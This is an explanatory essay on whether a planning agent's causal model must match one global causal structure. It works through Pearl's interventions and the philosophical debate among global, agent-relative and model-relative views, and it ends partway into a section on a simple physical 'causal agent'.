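# Whether a planning agent's causal model must match one global causal structure

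## What is a causal model, and what could it mean for one to match the world?

A causal model is a mathematical description of what influences what in a system, detailed enough to predict what will happen if someone interferes with that system. The field grew out of the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) singles out two later books as especially influential, one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and one by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Epidemiologists and economists use causal models to work out what a treatment or a policy will do. An agent that plans, whether a person or a machine, has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it has to compare the consequences of its possible actions before it acts.

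So a planning agent needs some causal model, even if nobody built one into it, but it is less clear what makes that model correct. The world may have a single causal structure, with the agent's model correct as far as it agrees with that structure. Or a model may be fully correct for the variables the agent uses and the actions it can take, with no further structure for it to match. Philosophers have argued over this for decades, and computer scientists have more recently proved theorems that bear on it. Both rely on the same few definitions.

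### Variables, graphs and probabilities

Low air pressure makes a barometer's needle fall and also brings storms. The falling needle and the storm are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other. This is a standard example in the philosophy of causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses it to distinguish spurious correlations from causal ones.

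The example has three variables, each with two values: the pressure Z (low or high), the needle X (low or high) and the weather Y (storm or fair). A directed acyclic graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Here the graph is X ← Z → Y. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so X and Y each have one parent, Z. Whether an influence is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. If pressure influences storms only through cloud cover, then adding cloud cover to the graph makes pressure an indirect cause.

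The graph also gives a recipe for the probabilities. The probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each variable, namely the probability of its value given the values of its parents:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

For the barometer this factorisation is P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z). The numbers below come from an example with the same causal structure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models, in which a potassium deficiency both makes a woman eat bananas and gives her migraines. The pressure is low on 20% of days. The needle reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days, and storms occur at the same rates. The probability that a day has low pressure, a low needle reading and a storm is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.162.

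A graph and probabilities that fit together in this way form a Bayesian network. For the network to be causal, it must also give the right probabilities when someone intervenes to change a variable.

### Seeing a low needle and forcing it low

Someone who sees a low needle on the barometer should expect a storm with probability 0.65, because the needle is low on 26% of days and there is both a low needle and a storm on 17% of days. If the needle is high, the probability is 0.12.

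Now somebody opens the glass and holds the needle down with a finger. Pearl writes this as do(X = low). The finger has taken over from the pressure as the thing that fixes the needle's position, so the factor P(x | z) no longer describes anything and drops out of the product. The other factors stay as they were. The general rule is the truncated factorisation:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over all variables except those in X, if v agrees with x; otherwise 0

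For the barometer, P(storm | do(X = low)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, which is the overall frequency of storms. Holding the needle up also gives 0.26.

| Probability of a storm | Needle low | Needle high |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sees the needle there | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Somebody forces the needle there | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call a Bayesian network causal if the truncated factorisation gives the right result for every intervention on its variables. Several graphs can fit the same observations, but this condition can rule some of them out. For example, the graph X → Z → Y, in which the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm, fits every probability above perfectly once one recalculates the factors. But the needle has no parents in that graph, so forcing it low gives the same answer as seeing it low,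 0.65. An agent with this model would hold the needle up to prevent storms. It could not find its mistake by watching the barometer, but it could by holding the needle for a few weeks. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note more generally that predicting the consequences of interventions takes assumptions beyond those that association requires.

The two kinds of prediction can even rank the same options in opposite orders. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. This happens because doctors mostly prescribe the drug for a symptom that only naturally resistant patients show, and resistant patients do well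 on it.

Holding the needle in place is a hard intervention because it sets the variable's value outright and cuts every arrow into it. A soft intervention, in Richens and Everitt's usage, changes the variable's probabilities given its parents, and may also change which variables are its parents. Suppose a technician services the barometer so that it gives a wrong reading on 1% of days instead of 10%. Storms are as common as before, but the probability of a storm given a low reading is now 0.87. Swapping the "low" and "high" labels on the dial is also a soft intervention, after which the probability of a storm given a reading of "low" is only 0.12.

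The distinction affects what an experimenter can conclude from changing a variable. Suppose she checks the air pressure every morning and sets a barometer's needle to match it. She moves the needle freely and deliberately, yet storms still follow the low settings 90% of the time, because pressure still determines the needle's position through her. For this reason the philosopher James Woodward requires, among other things, that an intervention not be caused by anything that affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable being changed.

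### What would have happened

After a day when the pressure was low and a storm came, we can ask whether the storm would still have come if the pressure had been high. The intervention formula gives P(storm | do(Z = high)) = 0.1, but that is the probability for days in general. It may not apply to this day, because the storm is evidence about the day's other conditions.

Answering a counterfactual question requires a structural causal model. This model replaces each variable's table of probabilities with an equation, vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ are the variable's direct causes and uᵢ are influences from outside the model. It also assigns a probability distribution to those outside influences. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. To evaluate a counterfactual, one first revises the probabilities of the outside influences based on what happened, then replaces the equation,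 then solves the model again.

Two structural models can agree on every observation and every experiment and still disagree about what would have happened under different conditions. Let u be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, representing everything about the day's weather apart from pressure. In the first model, a low-pressure day has a storm if u is below 0.9, and a high-pressure day has one if u is below 0.1. The second model has the same low-pressure rule, but a high-pressure day has a storm if u is 0.9 or more. Both models give storms on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of high-pressure days. If a day had low pressure and a storm, its u was below 0.9. The chance that the storm would have come even if the pressure had been high is then 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, in the first model and zero in the second.

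Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he associates with seeing, doing and imagining. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the next level unanswered. A planner choosing among actions in advance usually needs only the level of doing, so requiring its equations to be the same as the world's would demand more than the choice needs.

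### The transition kernel as a causal model

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, usually work with a transition kernel rather than a graph. The kernel, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ given the current state s and the action a. "World model" sometimes means this kernel, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term surprisingly ambiguous. Here it means whatever inside an agent, explicit or implicit, predicts how its environment responds to actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more narrowly, as any approximation of the kernel whose error stays within a fixed bound.

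The kernel is a causal model of the agent's own actions, even though it contains no do-operator. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) gives the reason. When the agent picks its actions on the basis of its own history h, no hidden variable influences the choice, so the probability of the next observation given h and do(a) equals its probability given h and a. This equality may not hold in data from somebody else's actions. If a previous keeper of the barometer pushed the needle down only on days when he knew the pressure was low, and his log leaves out the pressure, the log will show storms after 90% of his pushes.

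As an example, a robot looks after the barometer and chooses each evening whether to leave the needle alone the next day, hold it low or hold it high. A state consists of the day's pressure, needle position and weather. For simplicity, each day's pressure is independent of the last, so the robot's kernel is a list of eight probabilities for each action. For "leave alone", these are the products in the original factorisation, and for "hold low", they are the products in the truncated one. From these probabilities, the robot can work out that holding the needle does not affect the chance of a storm.

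The robot cannot tell whether the pressure brings the storm or the storm brings the pressure, because both belong to the same next state and it has no action that moves either of them. Suppose its graph is Y → Z → X, with the storm driving the pressure and the pressure driving the needle, so that the factorisation is P(y) P(z | y) P(x | z). Holding the needle removes the last factor and leaves P(y) P(z | y), which is the same joint distribution of pressure and weather as P(z) P(y | z). The two graphs therefore produce the same kernel.

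Shorter time steps can remove this sort of ambiguity if they show the pressure falling before the storm arrives. Pearl proved that the probabilities determine the causal graph when causes always precede their effects, no common cause is missing, and some technical conditions hold. But a kernel alone does not determine the causal structure within a single step.

### Matching exactly, on one's own actions, or by abstraction

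The robot with the reversed arrow has a false graph, but it still predicts storms correctly when it reads or sets the needle. On seeing a low needle, it expects a storm with probability 0.65, and if it holds the needle low, it expects one with probability 0.26. It would also be right if it looked at the pressure before deciding where to put the needle. Its predictions are wrong only when somebody intervenes on the pressure or the weather. P(storm | do(Z = low)) is 0.9, but the robot's model gives 0.26 because in that model pressure has no influence on storms. If somebody could create a storm, the robot would expect low pressure with probability 0.69, when the true probability would stay at 0.2.

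An exact match requires the agent's model to have the same variables, graph and probabilities as the structure it is compared with, and the robot's model fails this test. But it does match on the robot's own actions, because it correctly predicts the results of everything the robot can do, even if it gets other things wrong. This kind of match holds for a particular list of actions and may fail when an action is added. If the robot were given a machine that lowers the pressure over the whole county, its model would make a wrong prediction the first time the robot switched the machine on.

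Some algorithms don't need the whole causal graph. Those in *Causal Markov Decision Processes* (2021) need as input which variables the agent can manipulate, which are outcomes and which are direct parents of those outcomes, along with some probabilities, but they don't need the remaining arrows.

A model can also be correct by being a coarser version of a more detailed one. This is match by abstraction, and it holds when intervening and then coarsening gives the same result as coarsening and then intervening. (The formal theory comes later, with the question of how different agents' models combine.) Pressure is measured in hectopascals, and "low" covers many readings. If storms are equally likely at all of them, grouping them does no harm. But suppose half of the low-pressure days are at 970 hectopascals, where the probability of a storm is 0.98, and half are at 995, where it is 0.82. The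 average is still 0.9, so the coarse model still fits everything anyone observes about low pressure and storms. However, forcing the pressure to 970 gives 0.98 and forcing it to 995 gives 0.82, so the effect of forcing the pressure "low" has no single correct value until somebody specifies the pressure.

All of these comparisons require a causal structure in the world to compare the model with, and the technical literature tends to assume there is one. Richens and Everitt take the environment to be a set of variables that interact through causal mechanisms and include all their common causes. They call the network over that set "true" or "underlying", and they hold that such a set always exists. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe the environment by a full structural causal model and the agent's knowledge by a simpler causal diagram,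 and remark that existing work mostly assumes that environment and agent match. These assumptions are modest compared with the claim that the whole world has a single causal graph. One can believe that there is a true graph for barometers and storms without believing that it is part of a graph of everything.

The three positions in the dispute differ on whether a correct causal model describes part of one global causal structure. On the global view, a causal model is right or wrong depending on whether it agrees with a single causal structure that covers everything and does not depend on any agent. On the agent-relative view, what causes what depends on an agent's standpoint or available actions. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price hold a version of this view in which one event causes another if and only if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring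 about the second. On the model-relative view, people choose variables to suit a purpose, but the causal relations among the chosen variables are objective.

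## Is there one causal structure of the whole world?

On the global view, every true causal graph, such as the one for barometers and storms or the one for bananas and migraines, is part of one larger graph. The case for this view draws on statistics and physics.

### Adding the missing causes

In the 1950s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the common cause principle. If two things are correlated and neither causes the other, something else causes both, and the correlation disappears once we hold that common cause fixed. The barometer fits this principle, because on low-pressure days a storm has a 90% chance of coming whether the needle reads low or high.

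The principle also gives a way to repair an incomplete model. Someone who records only the needle and the weather will find a correlation, learn by holding the needle that it doesn't affect storms, and look for a common cause, which is the pressure. If the pressure is correlated with sea temperature, they will have to add either an arrow between the two or another common cause. A set of variables is causally sufficient when it includes every common cause of any two of its members. If Reichenbach was right, adding enough variables always produces such a set. Richens and Everitt make a similar assumption about a single environment, and the global view extends it to the whole world.

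That extension has a gap. Two people who start from different variables may each find a causally sufficient set, but the principle doesn't guarantee that their graphs both fit into a third graph. Defenders of the global view have to rely on physics for that guarantee.

### A universe that runs forwards

*The Fabric of Real Things* (Yudkowsky, 2012) defends the idea that a universe is "a connected fabric of causes and effects". On his account, a statement can be true or false of our universe only if it concerns things we can reach by tracing causal links, forwards or backwards, from ourselves. A spaceship that has crossed the cosmological horizon can no longer affect us, but it meets this condition because we can still trace it back to the shipyard where we saw it. Yudkowsky could not recall anyone else describing the universe this way using Pearl's sense of causation.

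The claim has content because a universe could have laws but no causal graph. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Causal Universes*, uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. He changes the rules so that one cell on the second tick copies its own state from the third, which leaves no order in which to calculate the states. On a four-by-four grid lasting three ticks, a computer could still check all 2⁴⁸ possible histories (about 281 trillion) and keep those that obey the rules. But the same starting grid allows one history in which the cell is alive and another in which it is dead, and nothing in that universe determines which it is.

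In our universe, each event seems to depend directly only on conditions nearby. Influences travel no faster than light, so what the weather does in the next second can depend only on what is now within about 300,000 kilometres. Over shorter times this region is smaller. Its state makes the rest of the universe irrelevant to what happens next, much as a variable's parents do in a causal graph. Yudkowsky says modern physics looks like a continuous version of such a graph. A reader's comment on *The Fabric of Real Things* contrasts this with a universe whose equations make every point depend on conditions everywhere at once, where no graph with only a few arrows would describe anything.

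This helps with the gap in Reichenbach's argument. If everyone's variables summarise events in the same spacetime, then everyone's correct graphs are coarse descriptions of the same network. So under the global view, an agent's graph would only have to match that network by abstraction, not exactly. The global view also explains why the robot with the reversed arrow was wrong even before anyone gave it a machine for lowering the pressure. There was already a fact about what such a machine would do. That fact is compatible with the model-relative view too, but under the global view it also belongs to the same structure as every other causal fact.

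Quantum mechanics challenges this picture. In a Bell experiment, two experimenters far apart each choose a setting for a measuring device and record an outcome. A common cause in the particles' past can produce only a limited correlation between the outcomes. In a version framed as a game, a common cause lets the experimenters win at most 75% of rounds, while quantum mechanics predicts about 85%, and experiments support the quantum prediction. Wood and Spekkens (2012) proved in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations* that any standard causal model that reproduces such correlations without letting the experimenters signal to each other must be fine-tuned, meaning that some variables are connected in its graph but are still independent because its probabilities happen to cancel exactly. For instance, a model could have an arrow from one experimenter's setting to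 the other's outcome. But the experimenters can't use this influence to send a message, so the probabilities must have exactly the values that hide it.

A defender of the global view can accept the fine-tuning and look for a physical reason for it. Yudkowsky instead argues that the problem arises only if measurement collapses the quantum state. Without collapse, he says, the wavefunction of the whole universe changes according to local rules. He says his argument fails if collapse is real, and physicists still disagree about whether it is. Even if he is right, the rules are local in a space where each point represents a complete arrangement of the universe. The network's nodes are therefore not events at particular places, and a defender would still have to derive the graph of barometers and storms from them.

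Gravity may cause a further problem. General relativity doesn't fix in advance which events can influence which, and in quantum theory, quantities that aren't fixed are uncertain. Hardy (2007), in *Quantum gravity computers*, concludes that a theory combining the two will probably have indefinite causal structure, with no fact about whether certain pairs of events are close enough in space and far enough apart in time for one to influence the other. This is a conjecture about a theory that doesn't yet exist, and causal structure might still be definite at the scale of barometers. But if Hardy is right, the global view would need something to replace a definite graph at the most fundamental level.

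### Russell's objection and Cartwright's reply

Even without quantum mechanics, local laws may not determine which way the causal arrows point. Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, argued that physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none. He compared the "law of causality" to the monarchy, a relic that survives because people wrongly think it harmless. In the astronomy of gravitating bodies he found only equations relating the state of a system at different times, which can be solved equally well forwards or backwards in time. For example, if a ball thrown straight up is 15 metres high after one second and 20 metres high after two, and gravity is taken as 10 metres per second squared, the two measurements fix its height at the start (zero) in the same sense as they fix its height after three seconds (15 metres).

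Russell thought that causes seem to determine effects, and not the reverse, because we describe effects vaguely. Many things can cause a man's death. But if we describe the cause as "a dose of arsenic" and the effect as the whole state of the world five minutes later, one cause has many possible effects. He also denied that ordinary causes guarantee their effects. A penny in a slot machine produces a ticket unless there is an earthquake first. If we add everything that might interfere to the description of the cause, it becomes so detailed that such an event will almost certainly never happen again. On his account, everyday causes are regularities in systems that happen to be nearly isolated from the rest of the universe.

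The slot machine is a weak objection to causal models that use probabilities, since low pressure can cause a storm without guaranteeing it. The symmetry of the equations is harder to answer. If the laws work backwards as well as forwards, the state of a small region just after an event determines that event as well as the state of a small region just before it. We can then use locality to identify which events are connected, but not which are causes.

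The usual reply is that causal direction comes from how the universe began. Things tend to be uncorrelated until they interact. A film of ripples spreading from a stone looks absurd in reverse because the ripples would have to arrive from all sides already coordinated. Many physicists trace this asymmetry to the unusually orderly state of the early universe, which does not depend on agents, though Price traces causal direction to the standpoint of agents. But the asymmetry appears in descriptions that group many microscopic states together, so the arrows might exist only in coarse graphs and be missing from the finest one.

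Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, agreed with Russell that causal laws don't follow from laws about which things occur together, but disagreed that we can do without causal laws. Her insurance company had told her that its policyholders lived longer on average than people insured by commercial companies, but that buying a policy wouldn't lengthen her life. French canal builders found that spraying oil on swamps stopped the spread of malaria and that burying contaminated blankets did nothing, regardless of what the builders believed or wanted. Cartwright argued that only causal laws can account for the difference between a strategy that works and one that doesn't.

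Cartwright proposes that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that holds the other causes of E fixed. Her example is smoking and heart disease in a population where smokers tend to exercise. With invented numbers, suppose smoking raises the risk from 5% to 10% among people who exercise and from 30% to 40% among people who don't. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers exercise, then 13% of smokers get heart disease, compared with 27.5% of non-smokers. Smoking is still a bad strategy for everyone. But we can see this from the probabilities only if we already know that exercise affects heart disease, so the proposal doesn't reduce causes to probabilities. Cartwright accepts that two worlds could have the same laws of association and different causal laws.

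This is a strong reply to the claim that there are no causes, particularly for an agent that has to choose between strategies, but it supports the global view less. Holding fixed every other cause of heart disease does require a complete list of those causes, which will usually go beyond any one agent's model. But the lists for heart disease and malaria could both be objective without belonging to a single graph. The agent-relative view can also accept the canal builders' discovery, since the discovery is about what happens when someone sprays the oil.

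### A model with nothing outside it

In the epilogue to *Causality*, Pearl (2009) answers Russell. He says that the equations of physics are symmetrical, but that comparing "A causes B" with "B causes A" means comparing two models, one with A's equation removed and one with B's removed. Suppose a perfect barometer obeys the equation "needle reading = air pressure", which is equally true backwards. If we hold the needle, we remove its equation, and the pressure stays the same. If we pump air out of the room, we override whatever had set the pressure, and the reading falls.

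Pearl imagines Russell protesting that there is only one model, made up of all the equations of physics. He concedes that if we include the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". The finger that moves a needle, and the arm and brain that move the finger, would all be variables with their own equations, and nothing would be left outside the model to override them. Pearl adds that scientists usually study one part of the universe and treat the rest as background, and that this choice creates the asymmetry that lets them talk about cause and effect.

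This refutes a global causal structure only if causation consists in responding to interventions from outside. The unmodified Game of Life suggests that it doesn't have to. Its rules cover the entire grid, with nothing outside, yet there is a definite answer to what would have happened if a particular cell had been alive on the fifth tick instead of dead. We can find the answer by changing the cell and running the rules forwards, even if nobody in the grid could make that change.

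The rules of Life have a direction, however, because different grids can lead to the same next grid, so a grid doesn't always determine the one before it. The equations Russell described can be run backwards, so if we imagine one planet in a different position, we can calculate a different future or a different past. The equations give no reason to keep the actual past and change only the future. Defenders of the global view again have to find the direction somewhere else, perhaps in the early universe.

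One reader of *The Fabric of Real Things* raised a related objection in the comments, arguing that causality, like probability, is useful only to someone with limited knowledge, because an omniscient being would already know what was going to happen. Another replied that a being who knew the path of every particle could still find a causal structure by describing those paths as the solution to a local equation. The reply shows that a causal structure could exist even if nobody needed it, but it too leaves the direction of causation unexplained.

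Pearl's remark also implies that a global causal graph can't be tested in the usual way, by intervention, since nobody can intervene on the universe from outside. A defender could still test the graph piece by piece, intervening on each piece from its surroundings. An agent that includes itself in its model has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it acts from inside the system it is modeling.

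### Accuracy and the space of possibilities

The pieces may not have a single correct description either. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a causal model is accurate only relative to a range of possibilities (a "modal profile"). In one example, a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. In one model, the pigeon pecks at a chip if and only if it is red. This model is accurate if we hold the factory's production fixed, because any red chip would be scarlet, but inaccurate if the chip could have been any physically possible colour, because the pigeon would ignore a crimson one.

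Even the right choice of variables can depend on the range of possibilities. Suppose two lamps share a switch and a single piece of copper wire, so only one can be on at a time. If we hold the wiring fixed, "lamp 1 on" and "lamp 2 on" exclude each other and must be values of one variable. If somebody could add a second piece of wire, both lamps could be on together, and the model needs two variables. McDonald concludes that causal relations hold relative to a modal profile. On this view, once we choose the profile, what causes what is not up to us, but there is no uniquely correct causal structure. This is close to the model-relative view, except that we choose a set of background facts as well as the variables.

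A defender of the global view can reply that the pigeon model is too coarse. "Red" covers shades with different effects, just as "low pressure" covered both 970 and 995 hectopascals. A model that includes the exact shade predicts Alice's behaviour correctly inside and outside the yard, and a model of the lamps can include the wiring. If an agent never leaves the yard, the coarse model may correctly predict the effects of that agent's own actions, but it will fail when someone brings in a crimson chip.

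This reply works for both examples, because in each we can turn the background fact into a variable. But the improved models also hold background facts fixed. Alice's response to scarlet depends on her eyesight, health and training, which depend on other things. A graph that held no such facts fixed would have to include the whole universe, and there would again be nothing outside it to intervene.

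## Do causes and effects depend on the standpoint of an agent?

An intervention has to come from outside the system, and in everyday life it usually comes from a person. Menzies and Price concluded that we cannot separate the idea of a cause from the idea of an agent, so they define a cause as an effective means by which a free agent could bring about the effect.

### Causes as means to an end

Menzies and Price set out their agency theory in full in 1993. They argued that our notion of causation comes from the ordinary experience of getting one thing by doing another, such as getting light by pressing a switch.

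Menzies and Price had to deal with cases like the barometer, because a theory that treats whatever raises an event's probability as its cause would wrongly count the needle as a cause of storms. They used what they called agent probabilities, which a person assigns supposing that she freely brings about the event herself. Someone about to push the needle down doesn't treat its low position as evidence of low pressure, so her probability of a storm stays at 0.26 and pushing the needle is not a useful way to get one. In *The practical arrow*, Price recalls their explanation that earlier theories missed this option because they followed David Hume in treating people as observers, although people also have access to the world as agents.

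The do-operator gives the same 0.26, but the agency theory reverses the order of explanation. Normally we would say that an agent should use this probability because no arrow runs from the needle to the storm. Menzies and Price instead explain the absence of an arrow by the probability a free agent should use.

Menzies and Price compared causation to colour. On one philosophical account, a thing is red if it tends to look red to normal people in normal light, so redness involves both the thing and the people. One objection to tying causation to agents in this way is that nobody can stop the Earth from rotating, yet its rotation causes day and night. Menzies and Price replied that an event can count as a cause if it shares its intrinsic features with something that agents can manipulate. Popa (2016), in *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity*, gives the example of someone who changes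 the Earth's rotation in a computer model of the solar system and watches what follows.

Menzies and Price used the same reply against the worry that different causal relations would exist for more powerful creatures. They argued that greater powers would change how well a creature understood causal relations, but not the relations themselves. Woodward thinks this reply concedes the main point. He argues that if intrinsic features make the Earth's rotation a cause, those features can exist without agents, and agency only explains how people came to have the concept of causation.

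### What a deliberating agent holds fixed

Price (2005) argues in *Causal Perspectivalism* that the direction of causation depends on the agent. He claims that creatures in a different situation could apply our concepts of cause and effect to different things.

Price's argument, as Popa explains it, starts by dividing a deliberating agent's world into Fixtures and Options. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to cover her hay. She knows that it rained yesterday, and she could find out whether someone left the barn door open last night. Both are Fixtures, one known and one knowable. Covering the hay is a direct Option, because she can simply do it. Having dry hay tomorrow is an indirect Option, because she can get it by covering the hay. She needs causal beliefs to get from the direct Options to the indirect ones.

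The Fixtures include the whole past, even the parts the farmer knows nothing about. Price takes his explanation from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a person's present choice is irrelevant, for her, to the probability of any past event. Other people may still treat her choice as a sign of the past. In Price's example, a woman in Berlin chooses a particular kind of doughnut, and an observer takes this as evidence that she grew up there. She may have forgotten where she grew up, but it still makes no sense for her to choose the doughnut in order to have had a Berlin childhood. If people chose doughnuts for that reason, their choices would stop being a sign of where they grew up.

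Watching oneself isn't enough to have an agent's standpoint. Price imagines an angel that sits on a Berliner's shoulder and predicts what she will do, but has no preferences and cannot act. Its presence might even disturb her behaviour in ways it can't foresee. He then imagines a mind with the same relation to its own body. This mind would know a great deal about itself but have no sense of controlling the future, because it never decides anything.

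We have memories and records of the past but not of the future, and physicists trace this difference to the growth of entropy (roughly, disorder) in our part of the universe. The laws of physics seem to allow regions where entropy grows in the opposite direction in time. Intelligent creatures there would probably remember what we call the future and deliberate about what we call the past. If A happens before B by our clocks and the two are connected, we would say that A causes B and they would say that B causes A. Price argues that their perspective would be as valid as ours, and that the mere possibility of such creatures shows that causal direction depends on perspective.

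### Woodward's interventions

Woodward agrees that causes are things one could use to change their effects, but he removes the agent from the definition. He defines an intervention on X with respect to Y as a change in X that can affect Y only by way of X. People can make such changes, but so can a coin toss that assigns patients to treatments, or grit that jams a barometer's needle, as long as the grit got there for reasons unrelated to the weather. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while the other variables in the set stay fixed. If no human could carry out the intervention, the causal claim is still about what would happen if it occurred.

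Woodward admits that this definition is circular, because it explains causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. But the definition doesn't mention beliefs, goals or free choices. He objects to the agency theory partly because it seems to make experiments pointless. If a causal claim were true partly because of what the experimenter believed or expected, it would be hard to see how she could test the claim.

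People still choose the variables. Woodward says they include the possibilities they are willing to take seriously, and that once they have specified their goals, the choice of variables is largely objective. What would happen under each intervention on those variables doesn't depend on the people who chose them. This account is the main philosophical statement of the model-relative view.

The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that if causes are relative to a set of variables, then what causes what depends on the perspective of the person who chose the set. Suppose a thermostat turns up the heating just enough to make up for an open window. In a model that contains only the window and the room's temperature, no intervention on the window changes the temperature, so the window isn't a cause. The window becomes a cause if we add the heating to the model, because opening the window cools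 the room when the heating is held fixed.

In his reply, Woodward revised his account so that adding variables can reveal causal relations but never remove them. For instance, pressure is still a cause of storms after we add cloud cover. Popa thinks this isn't enough, because researchers who take different possibilities seriously may choose sets of variables where neither simply adds detail to the other. X could then be a direct cause of Y in one set but not in the other. She concludes that Woodward's account again depends on agents, because they choose the variables.

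But the two researchers can both accept that opening the window doesn't change the room's temperature if the thermostat is working, and that it cools the room if someone holds the heating fixed. These claims are about different interventions, and both are true for both researchers. So the choice of variables makes a causal claim depend on the question being asked, but not on who asks it.

Price's stronger objection is that the notion of intervention itself depends on perspective. When we imagine intervening on the pressure, we cut its connection to what came before and keep its connection to what comes after. A creature with the opposite orientation in time could use Woodward's definition word for word and cut the connection to what we call later events. Because the definition already contains the word "cause", it doesn't determine which of these cuts is right.

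### Three kinds of dependence

In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) tries to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing three ways a concept can depend on its users.

The first kind is pragmatic dependence. Visible light consists of wavelengths between roughly 380 and 700 nanometres. We have a word for this band because of our eyes, but a physicist can say what is in it without mentioning eyes. The second kind is implicit relativisation, where the context supplies something the sentence leaves out. "It is raining" is true or false only of a particular place, even though the sentence doesn't name one. The third kind is indexicality, where a word such as "here" or "us" explicitly marks what the context must supply.

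If the agent filled the gap, either of the last two would make causation agent-relative in a way that threatens its objectivity. "Smoking causes heart disease" would then be incomplete until we knew whose standpoint was meant, and a researcher studying heart disease would partly be studying that standpoint. How serious the threat was would depend on what the standpoint included. If it included beliefs or goals, people could change what causes what by changing those beliefs or goals, whereas everyone the researcher is likely to meet would share a standpoint that included only an orientation in time.

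Ismael argues that causation has only the first kind of dependence. The example of the reversed creatures shows that a different relation could play the part in their decisions that causation plays in ours, but it doesn't show that this relation is causation. She compares the creatures to the people in Hilary Putnam's thought experiment who drink and wash in a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Most philosophers say that this liquid isn't water, whatever those people call it. Similarly, "cause" may mean whatever relation plays this part in our decisions, in which case the reversed creatures would be using the word for a different relation.

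When Ismael asked students and friends about such creatures, they disagreed. She thinks this is because nobody has ever needed a rule for the case. To use "near" and "far" properly, people have to know that what the words apply to depends on where the speaker is, but they can use "cause" properly without suspecting that it depends on anything about them.

She still agrees with Price that the direction of causation isn't a fundamental feature of the world. She compares it to simultaneity in relativity theory, where two events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another moving relative to the first. Similarly, the physical facts determine the direction of causation only relative to a frame of reference. She takes this frame from Pearl's distinction between exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values the model determines.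 We usually make the earlier variables exogenous because we want to know how our actions will affect later events.

The comparison works for the direction of time as a whole, but not for individual causal arrows. Someone who made the barometer's needle exogenous and the pressure endogenous would return to the false model in which holding the needle up prevents storms. A change of frame would have to reverse every arrow at once. Ismael also acknowledges that choosing a direction of time isn't enough to derive causal models from the laws of physics, and that philosophers haven't agreed on what else is needed.

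Popa defends Price's side in a different way. She accepts that agency is part of what causation is, but argues that causal claims can still be objective if the relevant part of agency is the same in everyone. People have different powers and goals, but they all deliberate with Fixtures and Options. They can also step back from "I can get Y by doing X" to "X is a means of getting Y", which she calls the perspective of the detached agent. In her example, an accountant who wants to be a writer can't afford to give up his job, so he treats it as a Fixture. He can still see that long hours in the office affect his writing, which is true whatever he treats as fixed.

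This answers Woodward's complaint about experiments, since the truth of a causal claim would no longer depend on the experimenter's beliefs. But it doesn't deal with Price's reversed creatures, who also deliberate with Fixtures and Options but put our future among the Fixtures. Popa's detached agent is also hard to distinguish from Woodward's possible intervention. If X can be a means of getting Y even when nobody can use X, agents seem to matter for how people use the relation, not for whether it exists.

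DeWitt (2026) defends such a view in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation* (listed with a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work). Some philosophers think that anyone who explains causation by its practical use must accept that causation depends on an agent's perspective. DeWitt rejects a premise of Price's argument for this claim and builds on Woodward's work instead. In DeWitt's view, human concerns and practices guide us in identifying causes, but the causal relation doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. DeWitt considers Ismael's position compatible with this view.

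### A machine with a causal standpoint

Perspectivalism can apply to agents that aren't human. In *Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism*, Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans (2023) describe a simple physical machine that they call a causal agent. It has actuators that do work on the world, sensors that the world does work on, and a learning machine that connects the two.

In their example, the agent fires particles at a low hill. Each particle has low or high energy, with equal probability at first. Low-energy particles roll back to the agent, while high-energy ones go over the hill and don't return, so the agent loses energy. At each step n, the actuator records a = 1 for a high-energy particle and a = 0 for a low-energy one, and the sensor records s = 1 if the particle comes back and s = 0 if it doesn't. Apart from occasional errors, s is the opposite of a.

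A feedback rule changes the probability p of firing a high-energy particle:

p(n+1) = p(n) × [1 − λ(1 − s(n))]

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. p stays the same if the particle returns and falls by the fraction λ if it doesn't. With λ = 0.1, p falls from 50% to about 17% after ten lost particles and about 2% after thirty.

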